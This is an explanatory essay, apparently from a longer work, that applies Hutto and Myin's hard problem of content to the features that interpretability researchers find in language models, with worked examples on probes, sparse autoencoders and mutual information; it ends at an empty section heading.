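# The hard problem of content applied to neural network features

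## What does it mean for part of a network to have content?

The hard problem of content is the problem of explaining, from natural facts alone, how anything comes to represent the world in a way that can be true or false. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin named the problem in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They were writing about human and animal minds, but the same problem arises for artificial neural networks, because researchers find components in trained networks that respond reliably to particular subjects, and often describe those components as standing for those subjects. Whether a reliable response is enough to justify that description is a philosophical question as much as a technical one.

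### Tree rings and a plaque

A tree in a seasonal climate usually adds one ring a year, so you can estimate its age by counting its rings. Philosophers say that the rings carry information about the tree's age, in a weak sense of "information". *The Hard Problem of Content* (Miłkowski, 2015) quotes Hutto and Myin's definition of this sense, in which one state of affairs carries information about another when the two "covary lawfully, or reliably enough". By this definition, smoke also carries information about fire.

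Now suppose a park keeper fixes a plaque to the stump that reads "This tree lived for twelve years". If the keeper is careful, such plaques will also reliably match the trees' ages. But if this tree lived for thirteen years, the plaque is false, whether or not anyone reads it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* draws the same contrast. If Colleen's spots mean measles the way smoke means fire, then Colleen has measles, but the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has it.

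The number of rings in a tree can differ from its age without the rings being mistaken. In a very bad year a tree may add no ring, so a tree of thirteen ends up with twelve. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, point out that a correlation holds between kinds of thing and is made up of many individual pairings, in this case of a tree with its age. The tree with the missing ring is a pairing that lies off the trend. A tall man with small feet also lies off a trend, and nobody thinks his feet are in error. If a forester counts twelve rings and concludes that the tree was twelve, only the forester's conclusion is mistaken.

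In 1977 the philosopher Dennis Stampe tried to explain how signs such as tree rings could misrepresent. He proposed that the rings represent what the tree's age would be if growing conditions were normal. Martínez (2025) argues in *Mental Representation* that this choice of conditions is arbitrary, because somebody has to decide what counts as normal. If scientists decide, the theory explains what the sign represents for them, but it was meant to explain what the sign represents for the system that contains it, in this case a tree, which has no part that reads the rings.

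### Content, truth conditions and vehicles

The plaque has content, but the rings do not. The content of a state is how it represents something as being, which can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Its truth conditions are how things must be for it to be true, so the plaque is true if and only if the tree lived for twelve years. Maps and perceptions are not true or false in quite the way that sentences are, so philosophers use the wider term "accuracy conditions" for them. A state misrepresents when its truth or accuracy conditions are not met. This is different from breaking a correlation, which is all that the tree with the missing ring did.

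Some philosophers define content more broadly. In a review of Hutto and Myin's *Evolving Enactivism*, Thompson (2018) objects to their tying content to correctness. In his tradition, content also covers how an object appears to an agent, including its relevance to what the agent can do. But the narrower definition makes the hard problem hard, and it is the one that matters when someone claims that a network's internal state is right or wrong about its subject.

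A content can be a whole claim, like that of "It is raining here now", or only part of one. In Martínez's example, the concept *dog* has only dogs, or the property of being a dog, as its content. The concept by itself is neither true nor false, and a mistake is possible only when someone applies it to an animal. A single component of a network seems more like a word than a sentence, so it usually makes more sense to ask about its activity on a particular occasion, which might have a content like "rain, here".

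The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content. In the park example, it is a set of letters cut in brass. The keeper could give the same content a different vehicle by writing it in French or in chalk. The vehicle also has properties unrelated to its content, such as the plaque's age and weight. Martínez notes that the word is also useful when nobody yet knows whether an item carries any content. Researchers can pick out a candidate vehicle first and argue about its content afterwards, as they usually do with neural networks.

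The brass letters get their content from English speakers, who have conventions for reading such marks. Similarly, "%" means percent and a red octagon means that drivers must stop because a community uses them that way. On the usual view, thoughts don't depend on interpreters like this, since a person can think about percentages without others first agreeing on what the thought means. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call meaning intrinsic if it would be there even if no outsider interpreted the system. Intrinsic meaning, as they use the term, may still depend partly on the system's history and its relations to its surroundings, and it does not imply understanding or consciousness.

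People can interpret a language model's output as meaningful, but they can do the same with a plaque, so this doesn't show whether the output has intrinsic meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad to show why one might doubt that it does. A learner who knows no language gets a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner can look up one symbol after another forever without reaching anything a symbol refers to. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position, with lists of numbers in place of the symbols.

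A defender of content in networks needs to find a state that can be wrong regardless of how anyone interprets it. Independence from interpreters is not enough. Tree rings correlated with the ages of trees long before anyone counted them, but they have no content because they can't be wrong. A plaque has content and can be wrong, but only because people give its words meaning.

### From text to a direction

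A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates the vector at every token using the vectors of the tokens before it, so the vector at the word "it" in the middle of a story comes to depend on the story so far. The vector at one token after one layer is an activation vector, written *h*, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. The model uses the vector at the last token after the last layer to calculate a probability for every token that might come next.

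A list of *n* numbers fixes a point in a space of *n* dimensions, the activation space. A direction in that space is another list of *n* numbers, *d*, which researchers commonly scale to a length of 1. The score of an activation vector along the direction is the dot product of the two lists:

*s* = *d* · *h* = *d*₁*h*₁ + *d*₂*h*₂ + … + *d*ₙ*h*ₙ

For example, in three dimensions, let *h* be (2, −1, 3) and *d* be (0.6, 0, 0.8). Then the score is *s* = 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. Changing the second entry of *h* doesn't affect the score, because the second entry of *d* is 0. Lowering the third entry of *h* from 3 to 0 lowers the score to 1.2. Geometrically, the score is how far *h* extends along *d*.

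A direction is a linear feature when its score rises and falls with some property of the input. "Linear" means that the score is a weighted sum of the entries of *h*, so each entry contributes in proportion to its size.

In early work on image networks, researchers looked for properties such as *red* or *vertical edge* in individual neurons, each of which corresponds to a single entry of *h*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this matching did not hold up in larger models. Many researchers now think that networks spread a property over many neurons, along directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are close to it. One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect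 a chosen property from the activations, and use its coefficients as *d*.

Training produces these directions by changing the model's weights, without anyone writing them in. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable in that context. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, and may use instructions paired with good answers, people's preferences between two answers, or rewards for completing a task. Neither stage acts on *h* directly, but the weights determine which activation vector a given text produces, and therefore which directions correlate with which properties.

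### One word for two things

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction inside the model and for the property that the direction tracks. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature," for example, may refer to a list of numbers or to the bridge itself. Williams and colleagues say this confuses the vehicle, which is the part of the model that does the representing, with the content, which is what it represents. They recommend keeping the two apart, partly because they raise different research questions, such as which properties a model has come to represent and whether the vehicles are single neurons or directions.

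That advice is sound, and the simplest way to follow it is to use "feature" for the direction and "property" for what it tracks. But the advice assumes that the direction has content, because it calls the property the direction's *content*. So far, the definition of a linear feature includes only a score that goes up and down with something. Williams and colleagues openly make this assumption. They hold that explaining a network by its features means treating those features as representations, whose function is to carry content and thereby drive appropriate behaviour.

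The word "representation" can mislead too. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find that many computer scientists apply it to any internal state that depends statistically on the input. By that standard, every layer of every network represents its input, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This usage is harmless as long as nobody infers from it that the state could misrepresent something.

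### A direction for rain

Take a direction in the middle layers of a language model whose score is high on passages that describe rain and low on most others. A researcher who comes across it will probably label it "rain". The label is the researcher's, and has its meaning on loan like any other English word. If the direction has a content of its own, there are at least three candidates for what it is about:

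- rain, the water that falls from clouds;
- text that describes rain;
- words that tend to turn up in such text, such as "umbrella", "puddle" and "drizzle".

A direction that scores high on text about rain could be about rain itself, text that describes rain, or rain-related words. These mostly occur together in ordinary prose, so the scores alone don't show which one the direction is about. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that it rained in Cairo, and the score is high. If the direction is about rain itself, the false report has caused an error. If it is about text that describes rain, the score is accurate. Now suppose the score is high on a shop's stock list of umbrellas and waterproof boots, which doesn't mention the weather. That score is accurate if the direction is about rain-related words and mistaken if it is about descriptions of rain. Two people could therefore agree on every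 score the model will ever produce and still disagree about which ones are errors.

The same difficulty arises for animals and people. The sight of a dog affects the brain through an image on the retina, so a brain state that correlates with dogs also correlates with retinal images of dogs. The question, posed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is what makes the state mean one rather than the other. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. The activity of these cells correlates with edges in the image, boundaries of objects in the world and small elements of visual texture, so correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the cells represent.

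It is also possible that the rain direction has no content at all. In that case, none of the three candidates is right, and none of the direction's scores is an error. A person who relies on the scores will still sometimes draw a false conclusion, as the forester did.

Hutto and Myin take a view of this kind about much of animal and human life. They hold that basic cognition, such as a frog's snapping at a fly, is skilled engagement with the world and involves no content. They accept that content exists, but they think it depends on language and on shared practices of making claims. In *Evolving Enactivism*, they present the problem as one for anyone who finds content in simpler systems, who has to explain it from natural facts without assuming that some states already represent how things are.

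If a direction's score in a network reliably correlates with rain, or with writing about rain, is that enough to give the score content that could be true or false? If not, does the network's use of the score, its training history or the structure of its internal states provide what the correlation lacks?

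## Why do Hutto and Myin say that carrying information is not having content?

In the fourth chapter of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin argue that a reliable correlation alone never gives a state content. They start from the way cognitive scientists talk. Scientists often write that the senses pick up information and that the brain then stores it, combines it and uses it later. Taken literally, this implies that the information already means something when it reaches the eye or the ear, so the brain could collect content from the world and would not need to create it.

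What could this information be? Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, goes through the chapter and reports that Hutto and Myin settle on an account by the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom information is what someone can learn from a signal. Besides tree rings, a usual example is a fingerprint, which carries information about whose finger made it. Hutto and Myin think that such examples have covariation in common and nothing more. Their argument then runs as follows:

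1. One state of affairs carries information about another if and only if the two covary lawfully, or reliably enough.
2. Covariation is the only notion of information on offer that meets the standards of natural science.
3. Content has semantic properties. A state with content can be true or false, can refer to things and can imply other contents.
4. Covariation between two states of affairs gives neither of them any of these properties.
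5. So a state can carry information without having content.
6. A naturalistic explanation of content may not start from states that already have it.
7. So a theorist who wants to explain content by information alone has to presuppose content or do without it.

Step 6 comes from what Hutto and Myin call explanatory naturalism. They borrow a test for it from the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who named it the Muggle constraint after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. An explanation passes if it appeals only to things that are "wholly nonmagical". Salis notes that the test is lenient, because it rules out mysterious entities but doesn't require everything to reduce to physics.

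In step 7, a theorist can either keep to covariation and accept that information is not content, or insist that content exists in addition to covariation, as a natural property that nothing simpler explains. In a 2013 review of Hutto and Myin's book, the philosopher Tom Roberts compares the second position with David Chalmers's view of conscious experience as irreducible. Future physics or metaphysics might find a place for such a property, but Hutto and Myin see no good reason to expect this, so they keep to covariation.

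### Why covariation has no truth conditions

The argument depends mostly on step 4. *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty* notes that smoke indicates fire without being a claim that there is one. If someone predicts a fire from the smoke, only the prediction can be false, like the forester's conclusion about the tree.

Miłkowski is one of Hutto and Myin's sharpest critics, but he accepts this step and gives a formal argument for it. Covariation is symmetric, so if X covaries with Y, then Y covaries with X. It is also reflexive, since anything that varies covaries perfectly with itself. If covariation were content, a tree's age would be about its rings as much as the rings are about its age, and each would also be about itself. Representation need not be symmetric or reflexive. A map can represent a park without the park representing the map, and most things do not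 represent themselves, though a few do, such as the sentence "This sentence has five words".

A one-way measure, such as conditional probability, avoids the symmetry, but it is still reflexive and doesn't supply truth conditions. Suppose that over 1,000 days a village has a fire on 100 days and smoke on 50, and that 49 of the smoky days are also days with a fire. The probability of fire given smoke is 49/50, or 0.98, while the probability of smoke given fire is only 49/100, or 0.49, so smoke is a better sign of fire than fire is of smoke. But the probability of smoke given smoke is 1, so by this measure smoke is also a sign of itself. And the figure of 0.98 only describes how often fire accompanies smoke, which doesn't make the smoke on the one smoky day without a fire a false report.

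Miłkowski has a second argument, which he traces back at least to the philosopher Franz Brentano. A relation holds only if both of the things it relates exist. If content were a relation between a vehicle and its target, false content would be impossible. When the plaque gives a thirteen-year-old tree's lifespan as twelve years, there is no twelve-year life of that tree for the plaque to be related to.

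Covariation doesn't supply implication either. Mohan Matthen shows this in his *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism* with Sally, who believes one thing and also believes that if it is true, something else is true. For example, she might believe that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off. We would then expect her to be disposed to believe that the match is off. But if we know only that one of these states covaries with rain and the other with the truth of the conditional, we have no reason to expect that together they will produce a third state that corresponds to the match being off.

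### Other kinds of information

Step 2 is easier to attack. Miłkowski points out that science can use at least two other kinds of information without assuming any content. One is structural similarity, as between a map and a town. The other is control information, an idea he takes from the cybernetics pioneer Donald MacKay, who analysed the meaning of a message by how it changes what the receiver is ready to do. The lamp on a stereo has only two states, but it can affect many of the owner's later choices. A computer display can vary in thousands of ways without changing what a blind person who has no screen reader is ready to do. The display still covaries with the state of the computer, whoever is sitting in front of it, so control information differs from covariation.

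Miłkowski doesn't think that similarity or control amounts to content either. Hutto and Myin could therefore replace step 2 with a weaker claim, that no natural kind of information is content by itself, and still reach step 5.

Matthen objects to a different step, Hutto and Myin's inference that a defender of content will need a notion of information "meatier than covariance". He replies that this doesn't follow, because states might carry information only by covarying and have content because of how the whole system treats them. Sally's case lacked a system that moves from the two states to the appropriate conclusion. Human minds do move between beliefs in ways that fit the content of those beliefs. Matthen finds something similar in vision, where some cells might respond to circles, lines and ovals, and an area specialised for faces becomes active only when these shapes line up as a face.

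This may not be enough. Suppose a car has one switch that closes when somebody sits down and another that closes when the belt is undone, and an alarm sounds if both are closed. The circuit goes from "somebody is in the seat" and "the belt is undone" to "somebody is in the seat and the belt is undone", which is a valid inference. But an engineer can explain the alarm fully by describing the switches and wires. The sentences come from whoever describes the circuit. Hutto and Myin could say the same about the brain's face area. Matthen would then have to explain why some such systems have content and others don't, or accept that the car has some too.

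### How much do the premises prove?

The argument might seem to support any of three claims:

- Covariation is not content.
- Nothing that philosophers have so far added to covariation turns it into content.
- Nothing that anyone could add would turn it into content.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 support the claim that covariation is not content, which Miłkowski, Matthen and Salis all accept. But these steps don't show whether covariation combined with something else is enough for content, because something insufficient alone may be sufficient in combination. The brass letters on the plaque, for example, have content only in combination with the conventions of English speakers.

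Showing that no known addition turns information into content requires examining each one. Miłkowski thinks Hutto and Myin misread their opponents. According to him, no current theory that explains meaning by natural facts treats tracking, similarity or control as sufficient. Dretske and Ruth Millikan add biological function, which makes their theories forms of teleosemantics, and Jerry Fodor adds a condition about what would happen in other circumstances. Miłkowski concludes that philosophers solved the hard problem decades ago, at least in principle.

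Salis reports that Hutto and Myin's reply to Miłkowski consists mostly of arguments against teleosemantics. In a later summary of their position, Hutto and Myin also reject theories of content that use only some combination of covariation, matching structure and biological function. They grant that functions bring in standards of a sort, but deny that these are the standards by which a representation is true or false.

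Roberts notes that Hutto and Myin's 2013 book leaves out Fodor's theory. Suppose that dogs usually cause a certain state in an animal, and that foxes sometimes cause it on dark nights. The state covaries better with "dog, or fox on a dark night" than with "dog", so if covariation alone determined what the state means, a fox would never cause a mistake. Fodor's solution, called asymmetric dependence, is that foxes cause the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped. On Fodor's theory, the state therefore means *dog*, and the fox has caused an error. Roberts allows that Hutto and Myin may think their objections to covariation also defeat this theory, but he says they would need to show it. Until they do, the book's case against the known additions is incomplete.

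The premises don't support the claim that adding something to information could never produce content. In a 2016 review of Hutto and Myin's book, Nikolai Alksnis quotes them as saying that "informational content is incompatible with explanatory naturalism", which sounds like that claim. But informational content is content that consists in information, so the sentence doesn't rule out content that consists in information plus something else.

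Hutto and Myin think that content exists and has a natural origin, so they can't believe that every addition would fail. In their later summary, they call the hard problem impossibly hard only for naturalists with "overly narrow resources". They want to use anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences to explain how shared practices gave rise to content. Some critics say that this exempts language from a test that everything else has to pass.

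### From information to basic minds

The seven steps don't mention minds, so to reach a conclusion about basic minds, Hutto and Myin also need the premise that basic cognition can work without content. One of their examples is the female cricket, which finds a mate by moving towards the male's song. They say that in the systems behind such behaviour, outside events reliably cause certain states, those states tend to produce certain effects, and selection favoured the systems because of both tendencies. In their view, this fully explains the cricket's behaviour, and adding that one of its states has the content "there is a male on the left" would explain nothing more.

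Hutto and Myin conclude that only "enculturated, scaffolded minds", which develop with the support of language and shared practices, have content. The cricket is still directed at its mate, but without content, which they call Ur-intentionality. Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014) add in *Extensive enactivism* that where there is no content there are no vehicles of content. If that holds for neural networks, and the rain direction has no content, then the direction is an ordinary part of a mechanism and calling it a vehicle is a mistake.

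This conclusion is less secure than the claim that covariation is not content. In his review of Hutto and Myin's second book, Thompson observes that their view of basic cognition rests on their negative assessment of naturalistic theories of content. If one of those theories succeeds, a cricket might have content. *Extensive enactivism* says only that the problems with information "tip the balance" towards theories without representation.

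Matthen also doubts that the examples are typical of animals. Hutto and Myin rely on robots such as Rodney Brooks's, one of which wandered around avoiding obstacles without storing a map. But real animals learn. The neuroscientist Eric Kandel found that conditioning changes how the sea hare, an animal with about 20,000 neurons, withdraws its gill. The change outlasts the events that caused it, and Matthen calls it a stored representation of a regularity in the environment. An enactivist can accept the lasting change but reject the word "representation". A path worn across a lawn also preserves a regularity, in where people walk, but nobody thinks the path is true or false.

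Matthen's dog example is more difficult for Hutto and Myin. If a dog has learned to expect food at five o'clock and the food doesn't come, it will sit by its bowl, whine, pester its owner and drool. A single association controls all these behaviours, which to Matthen suggests a distinct internal state that many processes can use. We would also naturally say that the dog expected food and was wrong. Hutto and Myin have to explain the behaviour without taking that description literally.

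### Using content before explaining it

Miłkowski argues that scientists may use the notion of content to explain other things even if nobody has solved the hard problem of explaining content itself. Researchers routinely rely on measurements without a theory of what makes a measurement objective, and biologists used the word "gene" for decades before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He adds that all parties have to accept that some statements are true, because anyone who argued otherwise would be putting forward a statement as true. He thinks this entitles them to assume that a natural account of truth is possible, even if they cannot yet give one.

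One enactivist answer is that the notion of content adds nothing to explanations of a system's behaviour. Matthen reports that Hutto and Myin approvingly quote Anthony Chemero, who says that once scientists have described how a system changes over time, they can predict nothing more by adding an account of its representations. Matthen replies that people can have such a description and still not understand what the system is doing. Someone reading the code of Brooks's robot might not understand one of its routines until they realise that it makes the robot avoid an obstacle. This is a fair point about explanation, but knowing what a routine is for is different from knowing what content it has, or whether it has any.

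Hutto and Myin had a similar dispute with the philosopher Matteo Colombo. He argued that positing representations in the brain explains something that other approaches can't, in particular how people comply with social norms. In *Neural representations not needed*, Hutto and Myin (2014) accuse him of confusing claims about what makes something a representation (constitutive claims) with claims about what scientists gain by positing one (explanatory claims). In their view, refuting bad arguments against neural representations shows only that such representations are possible. They also reject appeals to established scientific practice and to the possibility of manipulating and controlling neural activity.

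Colombo's side could fall back on a weaker notion of representation, with unusual content or none. Hutto and Myin say that such a notion is either unfit for its purpose or empty. In his reply, Colombo clarified which type of neural representationalism he meant and made some general remarks about the hard problem.

Miłkowski seems right that scientists may refer to content before anyone has explained what it is, but Hutto and Myin seem right that doing so successfully doesn't explain it. The early success of genetics was a good reason to believe in genes, but it didn't show what genes were made of. Similarly, if explanations that mention a "rain feature" keep succeeding, that is some reason to think that the network contains something worth naming, but it doesn't explain what would make the feature's score false.

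### Sellars and the Myth of the Given

Salis thinks the point about covariation is much older than Hutto and Myin's book. In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that perceptual episodes can ground knowledge without anything else the perceiver knows or can do. Salis illustrates the problem with two examples from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so it responds reliably to its environment. A parrot can squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red, but it hasn't mastered the concept, because it doesn't know what follows from a thing's being red. For Sellars, a state counts as knowledge only within the "space of reasons", the practice of making claims and justifying them.

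The comparison is helpful, but Sellars was writing mainly about knowledge, and a state can be true without being knowledge, as when someone guesses correctly. Someone could therefore agree that the parrot doesn't know that anything is red and still hold that a state in its brain is right or wrong about the colour in front of it.

Salis answers a similar objection with a later version of the myth, in which a person who is directly aware of something is automatically aware of it as belonging to the right category. He argues that covariation can't settle which category that is. The rain direction has the same problem, since its scores alone don't show which of the three candidates it is about.

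Salis thinks naturalists can still attribute representation to basic minds. Following Sellars and the philosopher Huw Price, he distinguishes two notions of representation that he thinks cognitive scientists have confused. In one sense, an animal's inner states represent its surroundings by keeping track of them, which covariation and natural function can explain. In the other sense, claims and thoughts represent the world as being a certain way, and they get their content from social rules about what people may assert and infer. Social rules aren't magical, so a theory that uses them also passes the Muggle constraint.

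Hutto and Myin could accept much of this. They too trace content to social practices, and they quote Price's remark that language users "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves". The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "representation". In a comment on Hutto and Myin's online summary, the philosopher Carl Sachs pointed out that they seem committed to denying that tracking states are representations, whereas Price counts them as one of his two kinds of representation. Salis calls such states representations but agrees that they have no content that can be true or false. If the rain direction only keeps track of rain, then on both views a high score on a dry day is not false.

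## Is a linear feature anything more than a reliable correlation?

A researcher can infer something about a passage from its high score on the rain direction. Whether the score also represents something about the passage depends partly on what researchers measure when they find such a direction. Most researchers start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores properties of its input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that had used the term by the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

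### The linear representation hypothesis

In symbols, the hypothesis is that an activation vector *h* is roughly a weighted sum of directions:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is the direction for one property, and its weight *a* is how strongly that property is present in the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every property has such a direction, from a weak version, in which only some do.

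The strong version is false. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. A single score that rose steadily from Monday to Sunday would put those two days furthest apart, although they are neighbours. The weak version, which claims only that some features are linear, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues point out that its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features.

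They propose a definition that deals with one property at a time. A researcher fixes a model, a layer, a collection of inputs and a function *y* that gives the correct label for each input. The researcher also chooses a loss, which measures how far a prediction is from its label, and a tolerance *ε*. The model linearly represents the property at that layer if and only if there are weights *W* and a constant *b* such that:

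average loss between *Wh* + *b* and *y* ≤ *ε*

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the share of wrong labels. So a direction that correctly sorts 95% of passages into rain and no rain satisfies the definition with a tolerance of 0.05.

This is an improvement because an experiment can now disprove the claim. But although the definition uses the word "represents", it requires only a statistical fit between the activations and *y*, which the researcher supplies. Lee and colleagues treat whether the network uses the property as a separate question, which researchers test by intervention.

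The choice of *y* can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and others on a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for telling black pieces from white ones were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The activations were the same in both cases. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other, so both describe the same board.

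### Finding a direction with a probe

To find a direction for rain with a probe, a researcher can proceed like this:

1. Collect passages and label each one 1 if it describes rain and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Run the model on every passage and record the activation vector *h* at a chosen layer and token.
3. Start with an arbitrary direction *d* and constant *b*, and calculate *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*d* · *h* + *b*)) for each passage. This is the probability that the probe assigns to "rain". If *d* · *h* + *b* is 0, then *p* is 0.5, and if it is 3, then *p* is about 0.95.
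4. Adjust *d* and *b* repeatedly to bring *p* closer to the labels, leaving the model's own weights alone.
5. Test the result on passages that played no part in steps 3 and 4.

A probe's final accuracy measures how well a weighted sum of the activations predicts the researcher's labels on passages like those in the test. Researchers call a property decodable if a probe can predict it well. Barez and colleagues warn that the probe may have picked up another property that correlates with the labels, and that later layers may never use what the probe finds.

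Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a probe that predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. The probe's success justifies the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not the claim that the model represents refusal there.

### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

A probe can only look for a property that someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a larger network's activations, looks for directions without any labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the method in two equations:

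*z* = *f*(*W*ᵉⁿᶜ*h* + *b*ᵉⁿᶜ)

*ĥ* = *W*ᵈᵉᶜ*z* + *b*ᵈᵉᶜ

The first turns an activation vector *h* into a long list of coefficients *z*, where *f* is typically a function that sets negative values to zero. The second uses those coefficients to rebuild *h* as a weighted sum of directions, which are the columns of *W*ᵈᵉᶜ. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

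The first term is the error in rebuilding *h*. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose *h* is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild *h* exactly from the first two, with coefficients 3 and 4, which add up to 7. It could also use the third direction alone, with a coefficient of 5. The penalty favours the third direction because 5 is less than 7. In practice, an autoencoder has far more directions than *h* has entries. For Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 directions, which is 32 for each entry.

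A person or another language model labels each direction afterwards by reading the passages on which its coefficient is highest and writing a description, such as "rain". Researchers score the description by checking how well it predicts where the direction is active in other passages.

A sparse autoencoder measures how well a few directions at a time can rebuild the activations, and the description's score measures how well some words predict a coefficient. Rebuilding the activations well doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations, each with 100 entries, from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9%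 of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%.

### One thousand passages

Suppose a researcher tests the rain direction on 1,000 new passages and gets these results:

| | Score high | Score low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes rain | 470 | 30 | 500 |
| Doesn't describe rain | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Total | 490 | 510 | 1,000 |

The probe is right about 470 + 480 = 950 passages, or 95%.

Accuracy is one way to measure a correlation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers who use probes are really trying to estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a property *T* and a representation *R*, it is:

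*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about *T* before *R* is known, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Half of the 1,000 passages describe rain, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Among the 490 passages with a high score, 95.9% describe rain, which leaves 0.246 bits of uncertainty. Among the 510 with a low score, 5.9% do, which leaves 0.323 bits. The weighted average is 0.285 bits, so the score removes about 0.71 bits of uncertainty about rain.

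The calculation also works in reverse. Your uncertainty about a passage's score is 0.9997 bits before you know whether the passage describes rain, and 0.285 bits on average afterwards. The difference is again about 0.71 bits, so the description of rain carries exactly as much information about the score as the score carries about the description. Miłkowski pointed out this symmetry in covariation generally.

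The 20 high scores on passages without rain are the probe's mistakes, because the researcher set it the task of matching the label "describes rain", but they aren't necessarily the feature's mistakes. Suppose the researcher relabels the same passages by whether they contain a word from a list that includes "umbrella", "puddle" and "drizzle", and that 480 of the high-scoring passages and 40 of the low-scoring ones do. The score matches these labels 95% of the time too, but now only 10 of the high scores are mistakes, even though the network hasn't changed.

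The score also perfectly matches the property of scoring high, which all 490 high-scoring passages have and no others do. Their mutual information is 0.9997 bits, the most that any property could share with the score. If a state were about whatever it covaried with best, the rain score would be about itself and could never be wrong.

It seems reasonable to rule this out by considering only properties that can be defined without mentioning the network, but that restriction doesn't single out rain. The 20 awkward passages might all be about garden sprinklers. In that case, "describes rain or a garden sprinkler" fits the scores better than "describes rain", just as "dog, or fox on a dark night" fitted the animal's state better than "dog". To count the responses to sprinklers as errors, we need some reason for preferring rain, and the figures in the table don't provide one.

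More testing can help show which property the feature tracks. The researcher could try stock lists of umbrellas, and passages in which people run for doorways and the gutters overflow but no rain word appears. If the score is low on the lists and high on the passages, it tracks descriptions of rain more closely than it tracks rain words. That would be a discovery about the network, but some passages would still fall off the trend, like the tree with a missing ring, and the researcher would have no more reason than before to call their scores false.

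### Does processing add information?

A defender of content might hope that a language model's activations carry more information about rain than the text did. Pimentel and colleagues proved that they can't. Their proof uses the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory by which no calculation on some data can increase the information that the data carry about anything else. BERT, an early language model, calculates its vectors from the sentence alone, so the vectors can't carry more information than the sentence. They don't carry less either, provided that different sentences always produce different vectors, because someone could then in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence. For any linguistic property *T* and sentence *S*:

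*I*(*T*; *S*) = *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*))

Giving every possible sentence its own arbitrary serial number would preserve the information as well as the sentences themselves do. But the serial number of a sentence about the weather isn't a claim about the weather, so the amount of information in a state can't be what gives it content.

Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT's vectors in eleven languages with those of fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without either set of vectors, 0.39 bits given fastText's and 0.23 bits given BERT's. Context therefore reduced the uncertainty by a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original amount. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It did better on the grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but by at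 most about 12%.

Processing can change how easy the information is to extract. A linear probe could not read rain from the clerk's serial numbers, but it can read it from a trained model's activations. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that ease of extraction matters and said that researchers needed a proper definition of it. In the same year, Voita and Titov proposed an approach, described by Barez and colleagues, that takes into account both a probe's accuracy and its complexity, so that a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can find it. Ease of extraction helps anyone reading the activations, and it helps the model's later layers use them. But it does not make the activations capable of being true or false, just as tree rings cannot be true or false however clear they are.

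### Control tasks

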